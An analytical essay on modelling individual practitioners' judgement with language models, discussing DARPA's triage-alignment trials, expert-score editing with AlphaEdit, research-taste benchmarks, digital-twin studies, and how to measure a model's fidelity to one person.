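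Mainali and colleagues compared this program with GPT-4 and GPT-5, steered by Hu's method of prompts and votes. The task was to choose health insurance for three invented people with high, moderate and low tolerance for risk. The two approaches did about equally well, though the case-based program was slightly better for the moderate person. That may be because it is easy to specify an extreme in a prompt but harder to specify a precise point in the middle.

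With any of these methods, one system can serve every medic in an army, because only a short list of scores changes from one medic to the next.

### Two medics and an injured thief

Ravichandran and colleagues describe a scenario in which a car hits a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief. Without steering, a model treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were more serious. After the team set it to high moral desert, the same model treated the other person first, on the ground that this person had more "moral merit".

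Suppose, in addition, that the thief belongs to the medic's own unit and the other person does not. The numbers below are invented, but the calculation is the one that Adams and colleagues use. Treating the thief first scores 0.1 for merit focus and 0.9 for affiliation focus. Treating the other person first scores 0.9 and 0.1. The distance between a medic's profile and an option is:

distance = √[(difference in merit focus)² + (difference in affiliation focus)²]

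| Medic | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance to treating the thief first | Distance to treating the other person first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Boyd | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Cole | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Software set to match Ames treats the other person first because Ames cares about who was to blame, while software set to match Boyd treats the thief first because Boyd is loyal to the unit. Boyd's software makes the choice most doctors would make on seeing the injuries, but for a reason most of them would reject.

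Cole cares about neither blame nor loyalty and would simply treat the worse injury, but the formula produces a tie because it compares only attribute scores. The injuries matter only if they happen to affect how the language model scores the options. This makes the profile least useful for the medic with the most conventional priorities. A developer could fix this by adding an attribute for medical need, or by having the software apply medical rules before it uses the profile.

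### Whether medics trusted the software

In an early ITM trust experiment, Cohn and colleagues tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors and nurses, and found that alignment did not significantly predict trust. They then simplified the scenarios, added estimates of injury severity and tried again with two attributes. This time alignment predicted trust for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not for the one about survivors' quality of life. It predicted trust for quality of life only after the team rescored the same answers with a new method that compared each person with a larger reference group. The new method may well be better, but because this result appeared only after the scoring changed, it needs to be confirmed with new participants.

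The later study by McVay and colleagues is therefore more persuasive. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64 of them. The team measured each person's attributes and picked the most and least similar of the available target profiles. Participants then rated their trust in decisions from software set to each of these two profiles and from a baseline model without steering.

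Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of 0.22 when the software matched a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Alignment therefore accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Poorly measured profiles tend to weaken such correlations, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger.

This weak correlation is compatible with participants choosing the aligned software over the baseline in 85% of forced choices. Some people give high trust ratings to almost everyone and others give low ones, which weakens the correlation but doesn't affect one person's choice between two options. A small advantage is enough to decide nearly all of these choices if almost everyone notices it.

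But the 85% does not show that people wanted software matched to them individually. McVay and colleagues report that the aligned and baseline software differed by more than the medics' scores varied. The medics may therefore have resembled one another more than the baseline resembled any of them. If so, a single profile set to the average medic might have beaten the baseline almost as easily. To test this, the study would have needed to include that profile as a third option.

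The team also checked whether answers to the written scenarios predict behaviour in more realistic conditions. Attribute scores predicted several of people's actions in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated casualties and how they reacted to a threat. The published slides do not give the sizes of these effects. The finding is still encouraging, because a profile that predicted only multiple-choice answers would be of little use on a battlefield.

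### The British trial and cyber defence

In October 2025 Britain's Dstl ran its own trial with ITM's methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The trial tested merit focus, affiliation focus, and how much medics value the number of lives saved and quality of life. Participants answered desktop scenarios, then worked through simulated mass casualties in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of an AI presented as a medic, which was set either to share their attributes or to differ from them, and said whether they would delegate to it. Dstl's March 2026 announcement described the trial but did not report its results.

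Participants did not learn that the medic was an AI until afterwards, and Cohn and colleagues also withheld this from their participants. Concealment prevents a general liking or dislike of AI from distorting the comparison, but in real use medics would know they were handing patients over to software. The effect of alignment might then be larger or smaller, and we cannot tell which from these experiments.

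DARPA had planned to move from small-unit triage to mass casualties in ITM's second phase. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), that phase now extends the work to cyber defence, where people must balance the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. If an intruder breaks into a hospital's network, experienced defenders could reasonably disagree about whether to shut it down, which would protect patients' records but cut doctors off from them.

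The move to computer networks is a good test of whether attributes generalise, since merit focus and affiliation focus have no obvious counterpart there. Kitware's software now estimates how relevant each attribute is to the decision. The company also reports that DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% in the first phase to 85%. That target is strange without a matching one for the quality of the decisions, because people can delegate too much. In CSIS's interview *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Turek said that people whose first experiences with an AI go well may come to trust it too much, and suggested planning those experiences to keep trust at the right level.

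### Similarity as a reason for trust

A system that decides as a medic does can still decide badly. In another ITM study, Smith and colleagues gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training and showed them an AI's recommendations. When the AI agreed with a participant's own choice, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Yet these participants had no good reason to think they were skilled at triage, so the AI's agreement was hardly evidence of its skill. The effect that ITM found in medics may partly reflect the same tendency to trust a system more when it agrees with them, in which case it would also lead a poor medic to trust a poor system.

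Supporters of ITM can reply that similarity is a sensible basis for trust when the disagreement is about values. Someone choosing a relative to make medical decisions for them would want a person who shares their view of a life worth living, and medical knowledge could not replace that. Similarly, if two medics agree on all the facts and differ only in their priorities, each has a good reason to prefer software that matches their own.

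However, shared values are only part of what makes delegation reasonable. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues formally that a rational person should also weigh how accurate the other party's beliefs are and what actions are open to it. Trusting an agent with every possible problem would require almost identical values and complete confidence in its beliefs. ITM's alignment score measures how similar the software's choices are to the medic's, but does not directly measure whether either of them understands the situation.

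The four attributes also probably do not all concern values. Whether to search for more casualties or stay with the present ones depends heavily on how many others are likely to be nearby and how quickly the present patients will die if the medic leaves. Two medics who both want to save as many people as possible may choose differently because one of them is wrong about how quickly chest wounds kill. Nobody may know the right answer at the time, but hospital records could later show which policy saves more lives. Treating the difference as personal style would preserve a mistake that better information could correct.

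### When the profile favours the medic's own unit

Merit focus and affiliation focus are more clearly about values, but they are also the attributes that software should be least used to copy. Suppose a medic's answers reveal a strong preference for soldiers from his own unit. Software that matches him accurately will reproduce that preference, and if ITM's hypothesis is right, other medics who share it will trust the software more for that reason. This would count as a success by the programme's measures, even though a wounded soldier from another unit would wait longer for treatment.

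The phrase "no right answer" overstates how open the law is on this point. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another. Dstl's example of merit focus is whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or a victim first. If the attacker's wound is more urgent, the Convention requires the medic to treat the attacker first, however strongly the medic feels about blame. Affiliation is less clear-cut because Dstl describes patients with comparable injuries, so medical need doesn't decide who is treated first. The medic still has to choose, but drawing lots would be fairer to the soldier from the other unit than choosing by affiliation.

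The programme treats alignment as an addition to competence. McVay and colleagues describe their goal as "AI beyond competence", and DARPA defines an attribute as something other than the expert's competence and expertise that shapes a decision. On this view, the software must first be as competent as a good medic, and the profile only helps it choose among options that a good medic could defend. From the start, DARPA also gave ITM a separate team for legal and ethical questions.

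This position is reasonable, but it describes how the software ought to work, and the steering methods do not guarantee that it will. In the thief scenario, a single instruction about moral desert was enough to make a model pass over the more serious injuries. To enforce the programme's order, developers would need to rule out medically or legally unacceptable options first and apply the profile only to the rest. They would also need to test competence separately. Cohn, McVay and their colleagues reported how much people trusted the software but did not report how its simulated patients would have fared.

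ITM's explicit scores do make such a bias easier to deal with than it would be in a model trained on case files, where a preference for one's own unit could be hidden among thousands of decisions. In ITM that preference is a single number, affiliation focus, which a commander could set to zero for every medic. The software would then match some medics less closely, and under ITM's hypothesis they would trust it a little less. Alignment explained only about 5% of the variation in trust, so treating the wounded more fairly seems worth that loss.

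## Nine proposal evaluators and the limits of stated criteria

In the Moment's researchers inferred a medic's priorities from the medic's choices. In May 2026, Lin and colleagues tried a simpler method with nine people who score business proposals. They asked the experts for their criteria and gave these to the model, which might also bring it closer to the experts' reasons. For most of the nine, the model matched the expert's scores less often with the criteria than without them.

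### The experts and their questionnaires

The proposals came from a 2025 research competition in which AI systems turned patents into product ideas. Three of the experts were language technology researchers with an average of eight years' experience, and the other six worked in the IT industry and had an average of just under six years' experience. They scored proposals on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need validity (whether anyone needs the product), market size and competitive advantage.

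After the scoring, the team gave each expert a questionnaire. The first questions covered their work and experience, and the next covered how they assign scores on each dimension. The last part had them score several example proposals and briefly explain their scores.

The team then adapted Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to each expert separately, using a small number of the proposals that expert had scored and keeping the rest for testing. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. The team compared few-shot prompting, supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, and model editing.

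### How AlphaEdit changes a model

Developers normally use model editing to correct single facts. If a model names the wrong head of a company, an edit changes a small part of its weights so that it names the right one. The same weights also help to produce many other answers, which the edit can damage. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that limits this damage by allowing only changes that leave existing knowledge intact.

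One layer of the model multiplies its input, a list of numbers k that represents the text so far, by a matrix W. Let K stand for the inputs behind the knowledge that the developer wants to keep. AlphaEdit looks for a correction Δ that meets two conditions:

(W + Δ)k = the desired output for the new input k

ΔK = 0

Because ΔK is zero, the old inputs still produce their old outputs. This is the "null-space constraint" in the method's full title.

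Suppose an input has only two numbers and W is (3, 0). The old knowledge uses the input (1, 0), which gives 3. The new input (1, 1) also gives 3, but the developer wants 5. The smallest correction that achieves this adds (1, 1) to W, making it (4, 1), but this changes the old answer from 3 to 4. AlphaEdit would add (0, 2) instead, so the new input gives 5 and the old one still gives 3. In a real model, this protection is only approximate.

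Lin's team treated an expert's way of scoring as if it were a fact of this kind. They made a handful of edits from the expert's scored examples and also varied how much the model learned about the expert: background only, background and stated criteria, or the whole questionnaire, including the explanations of the example scores.

### How closely the models matched

The table gives the percentage of test scores that each method predicted exactly, rounded to whole numbers. The last two columns show how many percentage points editing gained or lost when the team added more of the questionnaire to the expert's background.

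| Expert | Before adaptation | Few-shot | LoRA | Editing, background only | Adding criteria | Adding criteria and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 42 | 34 | 34 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23 | 44 | 44 | 32 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2 | 11 | 29 | 23 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9 | 30 | 46 | 20 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 18 | 23 | 22 | 23 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 15 | 23 | 28 | 28 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 15 | 19 | 31 | 32 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
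| H | 14 | 30 | 33 | 34 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14 | 22 | 34 | 39 | −4.3 | −12.9 |
| Average | 16 | 27 | 33 | 29 | −3.2 | −5.1 |

Before any adaptation, results ranged from 2% for expert C to 34% for expert A. After LoRA, they ranged from 22% to 46%. Expert D went from second worst to best, so a large initial gap between an expert and a model doesn't mean the expert is hard to model.

Lin and colleagues conclude that editing suits experts who already score much as the model does, while the others need LoRA. The figures support only part of this. LoRA won by a wide margin for D, and editing never beat it by more than five points. But editing produced no gain for A, the expert closest to the unadapted model, and lost clearly to LoRA for B, the next closest. Editing did best with the five experts in the middle of the range of closeness to the model.

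Even these comparisons are rough. The percentages for expert C are consistent with 43 test scores for the unadapted and edited models but 55 for few-shot prompting and LoRA, which suggests that the methods were tested on different sets of scores. The 29% average for editing is also higher than any point on the team's curve of accuracy against the number of edits, which rises from 16.1% to 21.7% after one edit and peaks at 25.4% after six. Picking the best number of edits separately for each expert could explain this gap. If the team used the test scores to pick it, the figures overstate the accuracy of editing.

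A more serious gap is that the paper has no baseline that always gives the expert's most common score. If an expert gives half of all proposals a 3, a program could match them half the time by always answering 3. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning how harsh or generous an expert is, which affects their scores but is only a small part of their judgement. The large effect of a single edit fits this explanation, as does its variation between examples. Across ten examples, the average gain from one edit ranged from 2.5 to 8.0 points.

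### Technical validity and innovativeness

The team also broke down the editing results by dimension. The "best" column gives the highest average the edited models reached at any number of edits.

| Dimension | Before editing (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18.2 | 44.5 |
| Market size | 20.2 | 41.2 |
| Specificity | 29.7 | 37.6 |
| Competitive advantage | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| Need validity | 4.1 | 8.9 |
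| Innovativeness | 1.2 | 6.6 |

Averaged across all edit counts, accuracy was 36.4% for technical validity and 4.1% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain that a reader can judge technical validity from the proposal itself, whereas judging innovativeness takes outside knowledge and a view of what matters. Market size fits this otherwise plausible explanation badly. When they introduce the dimensions, they list market size among those that often require outside knowledge, but after it turned out to be easy to match, they grouped it with those that can be judged from the text.

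Outside knowledge also can't explain a figure as low as 4.1%. Whatever the expert's reasons were, a program that picked scores at random would be right 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 10% on a ten-point scale. To do so much worse, the model must have often given scores that the experts rarely gave, perhaps by calling nearly everything innovative. That kind of error might be easy to correct. The experts' backgrounds may matter too, since all nine came from technical fields and may have had less settled views on customers' needs and competition than on whether a product would work.

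### Why the criteria might have made things worse

Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, raised it for A and left D unchanged. If the criteria made no difference, a split at least this lopsided among the eight changes would occur about 7% of the time. Most of the drops were small. The percentages for expert G fit a drop from 19 correct scores out of 60 to 11, and those for the other six experts fit drops of one to three scores each. These results are enough to say that the criteria did not help, which is surprising, but they are weaker evidence that the criteria did harm.

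Lin's team suggests that experts rely on tacit knowledge. An evaluator might recognise from experience that a product will fail without being able to say why. This would explain why the criteria added little, but not why accuracy fell, because criteria that cover only part of what an expert considers are still correct about that part. For the criteria to have lowered accuracy, either they were misleading or the model used them badly.

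The stated criteria may have been misleading because the experts wrote them after scoring. A person asked to justify past decisions may describe the evaluator they would like to be. For example, an expert who scored market size by asking whether they would buy the product might write that they looked for a large and growing industry. A model that followed the written rule would then give scores further from the expert's own. Explanations of particular examples should be less prone to this problem than general rules, yet adding them reduced the average further. Researchers could check for a mismatch by fitting a formula to each expert's scores, as researchers using the lens model did with clinicians, and comparing its weights with the stated criteria.

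The experts' standards may also have changed between the scoring and the questionnaire, so even an honest description of the new standards would predict the old scores poorly. To check this, the team asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25.0% fell by one point.

The paper doesn't give the number of rescored cases. All three percentages are multiples of one-eighth, so as few as eight scores could produce them: three unchanged, two lower and three higher. If there were only eight, the true share of unchanged scores could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. Scores moved in both directions, which looks as much like occasion noise as a change of standards. Noise would limit how well any model could match the experts, but it would not make their stated criteria misleading.

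When the experts rescored cases, no score changed by more than one point, but the edited models' predictions were off by two or more points 41.6% of the time. Unless the retest sample is very unrepresentative, inconsistent scoring by the experts can't be the main reason for errors that large.

The remaining possible explanation is the editing method, AlphaEdit, which is designed to attach a new answer to a specific input, such as a company's name. A scoring standard has to apply to proposals the model has never encountered, and it may not be stored in any small part of the weights. Adding a page of criteria also changes the input that the edit targets, so accuracy could fall whatever the page contained. The team tested the criteria only with editing, not in an ordinary prompt or in the LoRA training, and used a single small model.

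Giving the model another expert's criteria as a control would separate this explanation from the others. If G's model lost as much accuracy with H's criteria as with G's own, the method would be at fault. If it lost much more with H's, G's criteria would contain real information about how G scores. Until someone runs that test, the weak method seems at least as likely an explanation as tacit knowledge. Lin and colleagues have shown only that AlphaEdit could not use these experts' criteria, not that the criteria were useless.

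### Whether stronger models remove the problem

Llama 3.1 8B is weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might apply the same criteria sensibly. The closest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether leading models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, close to chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident in both judgements after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs.

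On those pairs, the team estimates that other researchers agree with the chosen preference 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. But Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability clearly wasn't enough. The team still thinks future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions.

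A reader objected in a comment on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort did help Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring one at a time.

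Written standards worked better here than in the study of business proposals. Most models did better with the scoring guide that the researchers had used, or with examples of the researchers' preferences, than with no guidance. The researchers had the guide before they scored anything, so it could not be a later rationalisation, and the models read it in an ordinary prompt. Both differences suggest that the problem with the nine experts' criteria came from when the experts wrote them or how the team used them, rather than from putting criteria into words.

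Even so, the models did not follow the guide reliably. A model can fail to apply a criterion even when the criterion is clear, correct and available to it. For example, the guide told the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models could read this instruction, but when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of their justifications relied on how well they answered it. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points.

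Poor agreement with experts doesn't show that a model has poor judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured results instead of agreement, by comparing how much computing a model needed for its experiments to reach a given score on eight AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The problems were fixed in advance, so this is a different skill from choosing between proposals. Still, the result makes it quite possible that a future model will choose better research than the experts but fail as a practitioner model because it can't predict their choices.

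*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. Its models used the research literature up to 2025 to propose new work, which the team compared with papers the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the communities' broad directions but matched their concrete approaches far less closely.

Both *IdeaTaste* and *TASTE* concern experts as a group rather than fitting a model to one person, and the filters in *TASTE* favour pairs on which researchers agree. From the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the original disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal. But they attribute 23% to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to different weightings of importance, novelty and practicality. A model of one researcher would have to learn that person's expectations and weightings, including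 those that colleagues reject.

The models did learn something about individual researchers from examples of their preferences, but they often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to favour. The examples helped some models but not others. The team regards the simple rules as flawed. Knowing a researcher's favourite techniques would be a start in modelling her judgement, but a model that relied on them alone would wrongly favour bad proposals that used them.

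## How to tell whether a practitioner's judgement has been captured

A model that has learned only which techniques a researcher favours will still predict many of her choices. Agreement is easy to count, but it can arise for reasons that have little to do with the individual practitioner. Developers therefore need to decide what the model has to match, and measure how well a model performs when it has learned nothing specific to that person.

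### Five standards of fidelity

The physician in the earlier example treats an elderly patient's pneumonia at home, partly because the patient's daughter lives with her. A model of this physician could meet five standards, the first four of which are ordered from least to most demanding.

1. **Same decisions.** On held-out cases, the model decides as the physician does. Here it recommends treatment at home.
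2. **Same changes of decision.** When a researcher alters one fact, the model changes its decision only if the physician would. If the daughter is about to leave for a month, both now choose the hospital. If the daughter becomes a son, neither changes.
3. **Same grounds.** The model relies on the same considerations as the physician and gives them similar weight, so it should also match the physician on combinations of facts that nobody has tested.
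4. **Same readiness to refer or abstain.** The model passes on the cases that the physician would pass to a colleague, and gives no answer where the physician would want to wait.
5. **Recognition.** People who know the physician take the model's work for the physician's own.

The fourth standard is hard to meet with ordinary files. When a physician refers a patient elsewhere, the file may hold only a short letter, so the model learns mostly from cases the physician kept. Recognition is hard to rank among the standards, because a close colleague may notice a wrong reason that counting matching decisions would never reveal, or may simply respond to familiar phrasing.

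Few of the systems described so far went beyond the first or last standard. The evaluation of INTERNIST-1 never compared the program with Jack Myers. Goldberg's formulas followed their clinicians' ratings fairly closely, Zambrano's models matched held-out rulings slightly better than a general model did, and Lin's adapted models matched about a third of the evaluators' scores. In the Moment compared medics' overall tendencies with the software's, which is a weaker test than comparing their decisions patient by patient. Med-Shicheng partly met the standard of recognition, with disciples as judges, but the herbs it prescribed overlapped with Dr Gu's prescription no more than those of several general models did. JudgeMeNot passed a recognition test judged by a classifier. The war crimes experiment varied the facts only between judges, so it could not show how any one judge's decision would change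 with the facts. None of these teams tested whether a model referred cases as its practitioner would.

### Ninety matches in a hundred

Suppose experts A and B decide the same 100 cases and agree on 80. A model has learned the 80 shared answers, and on the other 20 it picks A's answer or B's at random. It will match each expert on about 90 cases (80 + 10), even though it has learned nothing specific to either.

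If s is the share of cases on which the experts agree, and d is the model's accuracy at giving A's answer on the rest, then:

overall match with A = s + (1 − s) · d

When s is 0.8, 20 of every 100 cases are disputed. A model that guesses on those 20 scores 90% overall, and a model that gives A's answer on 16 of them scores 96%. The overall scores differ by only six points, even though the first model has no information about A and the second has a good deal. On the disputed cases alone, the scores are 50% and 80%.

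The remedy is to score the disputed cases separately and check that the model agrees with A more often than with B. In this example, the better model agrees with A on 96 cases and with B on 84, while the guessing model agrees with each on 90. Where more than two answers are possible, comparing the model with B also shows whether its misses match B's answers or neither expert's.

Twenty disputed cases are few enough that a model that guesses will get at least 14 right about 6% of the time and at least 15 right about 2% of the time, so it would take 15 correct answers to rule out luck at the usual 5% threshold. A developer with few files would do better to look for cases that divide experts than to add cases on which everyone agrees.

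The choice of B also matters, because if B is eccentric, any conventional model will look more like A. Several colleagues make a fairer comparison. So does a strong general model, because the cases where A disagrees with it are the ones where a practitioner model could do better. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, distinguishes professional competence (the quality of the work) from personal fidelity (whose judgement the system represents). It suggests comparing a model of a person with an assistant that has only been told the person's preferences. All the experts must also decide the same cases. In Zambrano's cross-judge tests they did not, so differences between courts could be mistaken for differences between judges.

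### Correcting for the expert's own inconsistency

Some disputes arise because A slipped, and A might well choose B's answer next time. It would be unfair to expect a model to predict slips, so researchers often apply a correction:

corrected agreement = agreement between model and expert ÷ the expert's retest agreement

If a model matches 72% of an expert's decisions and the expert repeats 80% of them, the corrected agreement is 0.90.

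Psychologists have adjusted correlations for unreliable measurement since Charles Spearman proposed a method in 1904. In language model research, a simple ratio of the model's accuracy to the person's own consistency became prominent through *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life and opinions. A language model then read the transcript and answered questions as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations gave the participant's answer 68.85% of the time. Two weeks later, the participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, so the paper describes the simulations as 85% as accurate as the participants' own repeat answers.

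A ratio of 0.85 can make a simulation seem closer to the individual than it is, because random guessing would have scored 0.33 and simulations given only four facts about a person (age, gender, race and political ideology) scored 0.71. The interview closed about half of the gap that those facts left: (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48. This share measures individual fidelity much better than 0.85 does.

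The ratio of a model's agreement with an expert to the expert's agreement with themselves can exceed 1. Suppose an expert has a usual answer to every yes-or-no case and gives it 90% of the time. Two sittings will agree when the expert gives the usual answer both times or departs from it both times, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. A model that always gives the usual answer will match the expert 90% of the time, for a ratio of 1.10. A model with a ratio of exactly 1 would match this expert only 82% of the time, so it could still improve a lot. For correlations, Spearman's method avoids this problem by dividing the correlation between model and expert by the square root of the expert's retest correlation.

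Dividing a model's agreement with an expert by the expert's self-consistency makes the model look better when the expert is inconsistent. Lin's evaluators repeated only 37.5% of their scores, in what may have been a tiny sample, so the 33% average match after LoRA would become 0.88. The ratio is also unstable for any one person. In five economic games, Park's team found an average ratio of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 2.83 across participants, which is possible only if some individual ratios were far above 1 or below 0. Averaging across a thousand people hides this instability, but the developer of a practitioner model has only one person to measure.

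The interval between sittings also affects retest agreement. After a short interval, a physician may remember a patient and repeat the earlier decision, which makes agreement too high. After a year, some changes will be real changes of mind. It is safest to report the raw agreement, the retest agreement and the score of a model given no information about the expert together. Developers should also measure retest agreement on the disputed cases, since experts are probably least consistent when the decision is close.

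### What digital-twin studies found

Researchers call models of particular people digital twins and have mostly used them to predict survey answers. Larger studies done after the first version of Park's paper found that many twins had learned what people in general would say but little about the individual each one modelled.

The broadest test is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which compared people with their "digital twins" on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. Each twin was a language model prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy was calculated as 1 minus the average error, with error measured as a share of the scale.

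| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (model's default answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the twins hundreds of personal answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over the default model, and the result was not significantly different from giving them demographic facts. The twins' answers were also closer to the default model's than to those of the people they represented. The correlation did improve, because the twins ranked people more accurately even when their scores were no closer to the right level.

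That correlation compares many people on one question. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes it from the correlation across many questions for one person, which Park's team used and which tends to be higher. A developer with a single practitioner can calculate only the second kind, which can greatly overstate how well the model has captured that practitioner's judgement. Every physician rates a heart attack as more urgent than a sprained ankle, so a model that does the same will correlate well with all of them.

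In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and estimated the typical answer for each participant's profile. The answers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated 0.59 with that typical answer but only 0.28 with the real participant's. Real participants' own answers correlated 0.44 with the typical answer, so the synthetic respondents were more typical than real people. Rerunning the model did not restore the missing individual differences, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that their profiles left unexplained. A practitioner model could fail in the same way if it learned how a senior cardiologist at a teaching hospital usually decides and used that to predict one particular cardiologist's decisions.

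A model can have a low average error and still fail on the people who differ most from the norm, and developers usually choose practitioners because they are out of the ordinary. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models answer a personality questionnaire as if they were the person who wrote a set of social media posts. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait and often gave central answers for people at the extremes. Giving the models the posts didn't consistently make their answers more accurate.

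Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling digital twins' answers among the people they represent would leave the group's average unchanged. The same idea gives an easy check for practitioner models. If a hospital has models of ten consultants, it can score each model against every consultant's decisions on the same cases. If the models match their own consultants no better than they match the others, they have learned nothing specific to the consultants they represent.

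With newer models and richer data, simulations now resemble their individuals more than they resemble the generic model, at least by this measure. A later version of Park's paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations given only demographic facts still agreed more with the model's default answers (75%) than with the real person (61%). Those given both an interview and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the default answers 64%. The participants agreed with themselves 80% of the time.

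Results in the same version of the paper also suggest caution about predicting decisions rather than opinions. In economic games with real money, the simulations' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Models fine-tuned on participants' responses had the lowest errors, 0.24 and 0.25, but Park, Zou and colleagues found that they gave nearly everyone the same answer. Practitioner models have one advantage over these simulations, because a physician's files contain past decisions of the same kind the model has to predict.

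### Dennett and the PET reports

One way to test a model is to see whether experts can tell its answers from the practitioner's. In an early test of this kind, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and to the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without selecting the best. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer out of the five 51% of the time. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the team had expected 80%. The model had four chances to produce a convincing answer to each question, so a single typical answer would probably have deceived fewer experts.

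One question was whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs. The model answered that some existing robots already had them, and 11 of the 25 experts took this for Dennett's answer. Only five chose his real answer, in which he denied that present machines have beliefs and recommended having a baby instead. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) explains that the experts were relying on the view Dennett had held for most of his career. Dennett became more sceptical about AI in later years, but those years made up a small part of the training text.

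Schwitzgebel thinks the model captured Dennett's content better than his style, because it lacked his wit. If so, the test is some evidence that a model can reproduce a person's conclusions as well as their manner, but much weaker evidence that it can reproduce their reasoning. A model can repeat a position that Dennett often published without being able to work out what he would say about a new argument, and this one did not follow him when he changed his mind. Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma later built e-Schwitz, a replica of Schwitzgebel, and argued that such systems must trade fidelity against novelty, because a replica perfectly faithful to the existing writings could only quote them, while one with too much novelty would be generic.

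The second test comes from nuclear medicine. A PET scan shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. The physician's report lists the findings, then interprets them in a short "impression". In *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained models on reports by 65 physicians to write the impression from the findings. A token added to the input identified the physician. Three physicians then scored impressions from 1 to 5 by how little editing the impressions needed.

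| Impression | Average score |
|---|---|
| The physician's own original | 4.75 |
| The model's draft in the physician's own style | 4.08 |
| A colleague's original | 4.03 |

The model's drafts seem to have equalled colleagues' work, but physicians marked the model down mainly for factual errors and unsuitable recommendations, and their colleagues mainly for poor organisation and unnecessary findings. The model's familiar style may have made up for mistakes that matter more to the patient. The physicians may also have recognised some of their own originals, since nothing prevented them from remembering a case.

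Changing the identifying token from one physician to another altered the length, detail and phrasing of an impression, while the diagnoses stayed similar. This is good evidence that the model had learned each physician's writing style, but almost no evidence that it had learned how they reason, because a physician had already examined the scan and chosen which findings to record before the model wrote anything.

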